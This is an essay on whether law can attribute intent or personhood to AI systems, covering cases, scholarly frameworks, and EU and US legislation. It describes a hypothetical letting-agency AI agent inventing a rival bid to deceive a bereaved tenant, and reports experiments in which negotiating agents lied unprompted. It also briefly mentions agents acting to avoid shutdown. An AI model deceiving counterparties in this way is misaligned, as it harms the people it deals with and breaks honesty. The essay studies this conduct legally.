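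The majority looked to the programmer because B2C2's software was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so the software could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. They asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. They considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, because a programmer who learns of a mistake later and leaves the program running is also taking advantage of it. Boonen had thought such trades unlikely and had no sinister motive. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, which was not a term of the contract, and they upheld the contracts.

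Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown", and Mance thought anyone would have seen at once that the trades resulted from a fundamental error. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and that people who use them have not agreed to every result of a malfunction.

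Neither approach requires the software to have known or intended anything. The majority relied on a state of mind that Boonen actually had, although he had never considered these particular trades, while Mance relied on one that nobody had at the time. Mance's method is more natural when a program does something its maker never thought about, but using it means deciding what is fair more than finding out what anyone intended.

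The majority's method becomes harder to apply when a programmer cannot say what a program will do. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for computers that could be "said to have a mind of their own", which was how the court described artificial intelligence. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose mental state should count in such a case. But the majority's method depends on how much the programmer could foresee, so determinism is probably the wrong place to draw the line. A language model with sampling switched off is deterministic, yet its developer may still have no idea what it will offer in a negotiation. A simple program that uses random numbers may be easier to predict than a large one that does not.

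### Gervais and Nay on what intent does in law

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that legal intent has always been more than a description of someone's state of mind. Judges use it to decide which promises are binding, how much blame someone deserves, and when a risk calls for stricter duties. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American case from 1954, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious to the buyer.

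Gervais and Nay's account fits contract law better than criminal law. A defendant's intention is something more than the conduct from which judges infer it, just as an infection is more than the fever from which a doctor infers it. In *RP*, the Australian judges wanted evidence of what the boy had actually understood. Gervais and Nay themselves refuse to ascribe a guilty mind to AI, because punishment is meant for someone whom others can meaningfully blame. So the law still seems to require a real mind where it comes closest to moral blame.

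They separate three questions that debates about AI often conflate. Status concerns whether something is a legal person, an entity that can hold legal rights and duties. Attribution concerns whom a court should treat as having intended an act and as responsible for it. Governance concerns how to manage risk and pay victims, through means such as regulation and insurance. An employer can be liable for what an employee does at work, and they think a company can likewise be liable for what its AI does, even though the AI is not a legal person.

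Attributing intent to an AI does not seem to make it a legal person. One might object that a court that treats an AI's act as intentional seems to treat the AI as a person. Gervais and Nay reply that a finding of intent for one legal purpose does not carry over to others, whereas a legal person normally has its status across the law. Attribution also gives the AI no rights and leaves a human or company responsible. A judge can decide that an AI's lie was deliberate in the sense that matters to the customer, and then order the company that used the AI to pay.

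### Five factors and an invented letting agency

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional. Suppose a letting agency tells an AI agent to let its empty flats for the highest rent it can get. An applicant offers £900 a month for one, and the AI agent falsely replies that someone else has offered £950. The applicant believes it and raises his offer to £960.

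1. Autonomy and initiative: how far the system's conduct goes beyond its instructions. Nobody told the AI agent to invent a rival.
2. Goal persistence: whether the system keeps adapting to obstacles in pursuit of an objective. It had first offered him a longer lease, and turned to the false bid only when that failed to raise the rent.
3. Inducement of reliance: whether its makers or users designed it to win trust. The agency gave it the name Anna and had it ask how he was coping.
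4. Opacity: whether anyone can reconstruct why it acted as it did. The agency kept no logs.
5. Deployment context: whether the setting is risky or the users are vulnerable. He needs somewhere to live and has just lost his wife.

All five favour treating the false bid as a deliberate lie if he sues for misrepresentation. The agency could then hardly describe it as a glitch, and he could claim the £720 that the lie cost him over a year. A fraud prosecution, however, would need a human who knew what the system was doing. A manager who had read complaints about invented bids and left the system running could well meet that requirement.

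Only the first two factors have much to do with intention. A program that picked rents at random could be impossible to explain, have a friendly name and deal with grieving people, but it would not be trying to achieve anything. The last three are reasons to make a company answer for harm, whether or not the system was pursuing a goal. Gervais and Nay can accept this, since they use "intentional" as a label that triggers legal consequences. But they give the factors no weights, so two judges could reach different results whenever the factors conflict.

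They also ran two experiments to see whether current AI agents behave in ways that courts usually treat as evidence of intent. In the first, they told an agent to build a piece of web software and then sabotaged its work with missing components, refused permissions and corrupted files. Across 50 trials, the agent kept changing its approach but never changed its goal. This is some evidence of persistence, although an agent given only one task has little reason to switch goals.

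In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and reached a deal every time. They often lied without being told to, for instance by inventing budget limits, so invented bids like the one in the letting agency are a realistic worry. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran both experiments and made the first assessment of the results with little human guidance, so the experiments would benefit from independent replication.

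### The responsibility gap and the opposite worry

Suppose the letting agency had tested its system carefully, kept full logs and watched for complaints, and the AI agent had lied anyway. It would be hard to find anyone to blame. This is the responsibility gap that List compared with the Herald disaster. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Matthias argued for it roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it.
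2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse.
3. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is in use, so neither of them can predict or fully control what it will do.
4. Nobody can then fairly be held responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that the traditional idea of responsibility cannot close.

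The third step is weaker than it seems, because someone who cannot predict what a machine will do usually knows that he cannot. Gervais and Nay therefore focus on the decision to use the machine rather than the moment of harm. Under the American Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if he did not foresee exactly how things would go wrong. Gervais and Nay add that a company that avoids testing its system in order to stay ignorant of what it does should be treated as if it knew.

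Victims can also receive compensation without anyone being at fault. The keeper of a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful he was, and the court does not need to decide what the tiger intended. Legislators could apply the same rule to AI, or require its users to insure it. Matthias's responsibility gap would then cover only harm that people caused despite taking every reasonable precaution. We usually call such harm an accident, and it is not obvious that someone must always be to blame for it.

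Mark Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would fill the gap partly with the machines themselves, arguing that people can extend responsibility to AI agents where tracing a decision back to any human becomes impractical. He imagines an AI agent's status changing gradually from artefact to minor to responsible individual. But, as List said of such gaps, the machine would still have to be fit to take the blame. Courts treat children differently as they grow up because they understand more, and an AI agent would need to make similar progress. Burgess himself leaves ultimate responsibility with the agent's owner.

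Critics of artificial agency have the opposite worry, that calling a machine an agent will help people escape blame they deserve. In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against legal personhood for robots, fearing that companies would use robots with that status to shield themselves from liability. Air Canada's defence, as Rivers understood it, would have had much the same effect, since Moffatt could not have collected $650.88 from a chatbot.

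People can blame an AI for harm even if the law gives it no legal status. Gervais and Nay point out that if a court treats an AI's behaviour as a mechanical event, the developer, the company using it and the customer can each say that the system acted by itself. Treating the behaviour as deliberate and attributing it to a company blocks this excuse. California's legislature blocked it more directly with a law signed in October 2025. According to Mondaq, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend themselves by saying that it caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

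### Electronic persons in Europe

In a non-binding resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots "the status of electronic persons", which would make them responsible for making good the damage they caused. Parliament also stated that for the present a human had to be responsible.

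More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do and was influenced too much by science fiction. They also argued that no existing form of legal personhood suited a robot. A status modelled on that of a human being would give the robot human rights, such as a right to dignity, while one modelled on that of a company would require humans to represent and direct the robot.

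The point about human rights is weaker than the others, since legislators can choose which rights and duties to give a legal person. Companies, for example, have no right to marry. The legal scholars Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger, whose work Gervais and Nay discuss, think that legal personhood is only a set of rules assigning such rights and duties. They think the Parliament's proposal failed because it left unclear which rules the set would include.

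The Commission did not take up the suggestion. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they caused could generally be traced to risks that existing persons had created. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make it easier for victims to prove that an AI had caused their loss, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. A separate directive on defective products, which member states must apply from December 2026, covers software and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault.

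### American laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood before anyone has seriously tried to introduce it. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". North Dakota excluded much the same things from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, land, plants, weather or bodies of water, among other things.

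House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. Their owners or users would be responsible for any harm the systems caused. The bill was before a state House committee at the end of 2025. Legislators in Missouri have proposed similar rules under the title AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act.

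A legislature can decide what counts as a legal person, but declaring AI systems nonsentient does not make them so. The Ohio bill's rules on property and liability would work equally well without that declaration. Laws like Utah's do not stop courts from attributing intent to AI systems. A judge in Salt Lake City could still find that the letting agency's AI had lied deliberately and order the agency to pay.

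The ban on managing companies matters because, according to Gervais and Nay, the laws of several states already allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is the legal person and can own property and sign contracts, while the AI makes its decisions. A law that only denies the AI personhood might not prevent this.

### The Whanganui River

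Utah's legislators had a reason to mention bodies of water, because New Zealand had already made a river a legal person. Its parliament gave the Whanganui River that status in March 2017, a month after the European Parliament's vote. The Te Awa Tupua Act describes the river as an indivisible and living whole, from the mountains to the sea, and gives it the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. Two people act on its behalf, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. The act settled a dispute that Māori had pursued since the nineteenth century, and it reflects their view of the river as an ancestor.

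The river can own property and go to court through its representatives, but nobody has to show that it intends anything. Fourie points out that newborn babies are also legal persons, although they can do very little in law for themselves. He distinguishes legal personhood from legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting.

So an entity can be a legal person without acting intentionally, and its personhood is not evidence that it does. If a parliament made an AI system a legal person, that would be no more evidence that the system has a mind than the 2017 act is evidence that the river has one. People who oppose AI personhood because machines have no minds therefore need another argument.

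### The case for limited personhood

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes a limited legal status for AI systems, for practical purposes such as deciding who is liable, making long-term contracts possible and keeping assets together. Companies, trusts and states already have legal powers without being conscious, so an AI system would not need to be conscious to have this status.

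The best case for the proposal concerns victims who cannot find anyone to sue. The operator of MJ Rathbun, for example, has never given a name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises two remedies that Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe. Each AI agent could be tied to a legally responsible human, or it could become a legal person with its own assets, from which courts could pay victims. Under the second remedy, someone injured by an agent could claim against its assets without finding out who had started it or which of several companies was at fault.

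A related proposal is the "A-corp", a corporate form for AI agents. It is partly meant to help courts identify which AI did something, which is difficult when one agent can have ten copies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the objection that penalties cannot work on something without fear or desire by arguing that an agent with a goal might act to avoid losing the money it needs, just as it might act to avoid being switched off.

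Gervais and Nay call personhood "a blunt instrument" and argue that it could shift blame away from people who still control the system. For example, suppose the letting agency puts £50,000 into its AI agent's fund and the agent then cheats tenants out of £2 million. If the tenants can claim only against the agent, they lose £1.95 million, and the agency keeps whatever profit it made. Ordinary companies also limit their owners' losses, but a court can disqualify or imprison a director who commits fraud. Disqualifying an AI agent would achieve little if its owner could start a copy.

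Supporters could answer that the fund should add to the owner's liability rather than replace it. That would remove most of the danger, but also much of the reason for making the agent a person, because compulsory insurance could pay the victims just as well. Anonymous operators don't justify personhood either, because officials who could make every agent register a fund could also make it register an owner, and an operator who evaded one rule would probably evade the other. Personhood would add most where an agent had outlived its owner, or where so many people helped run it that none of them could sensibly be held responsible for all of it. Even then, officials could appoint someone to manage its money and respond to claims, as New Zealand's parliament did for the river.
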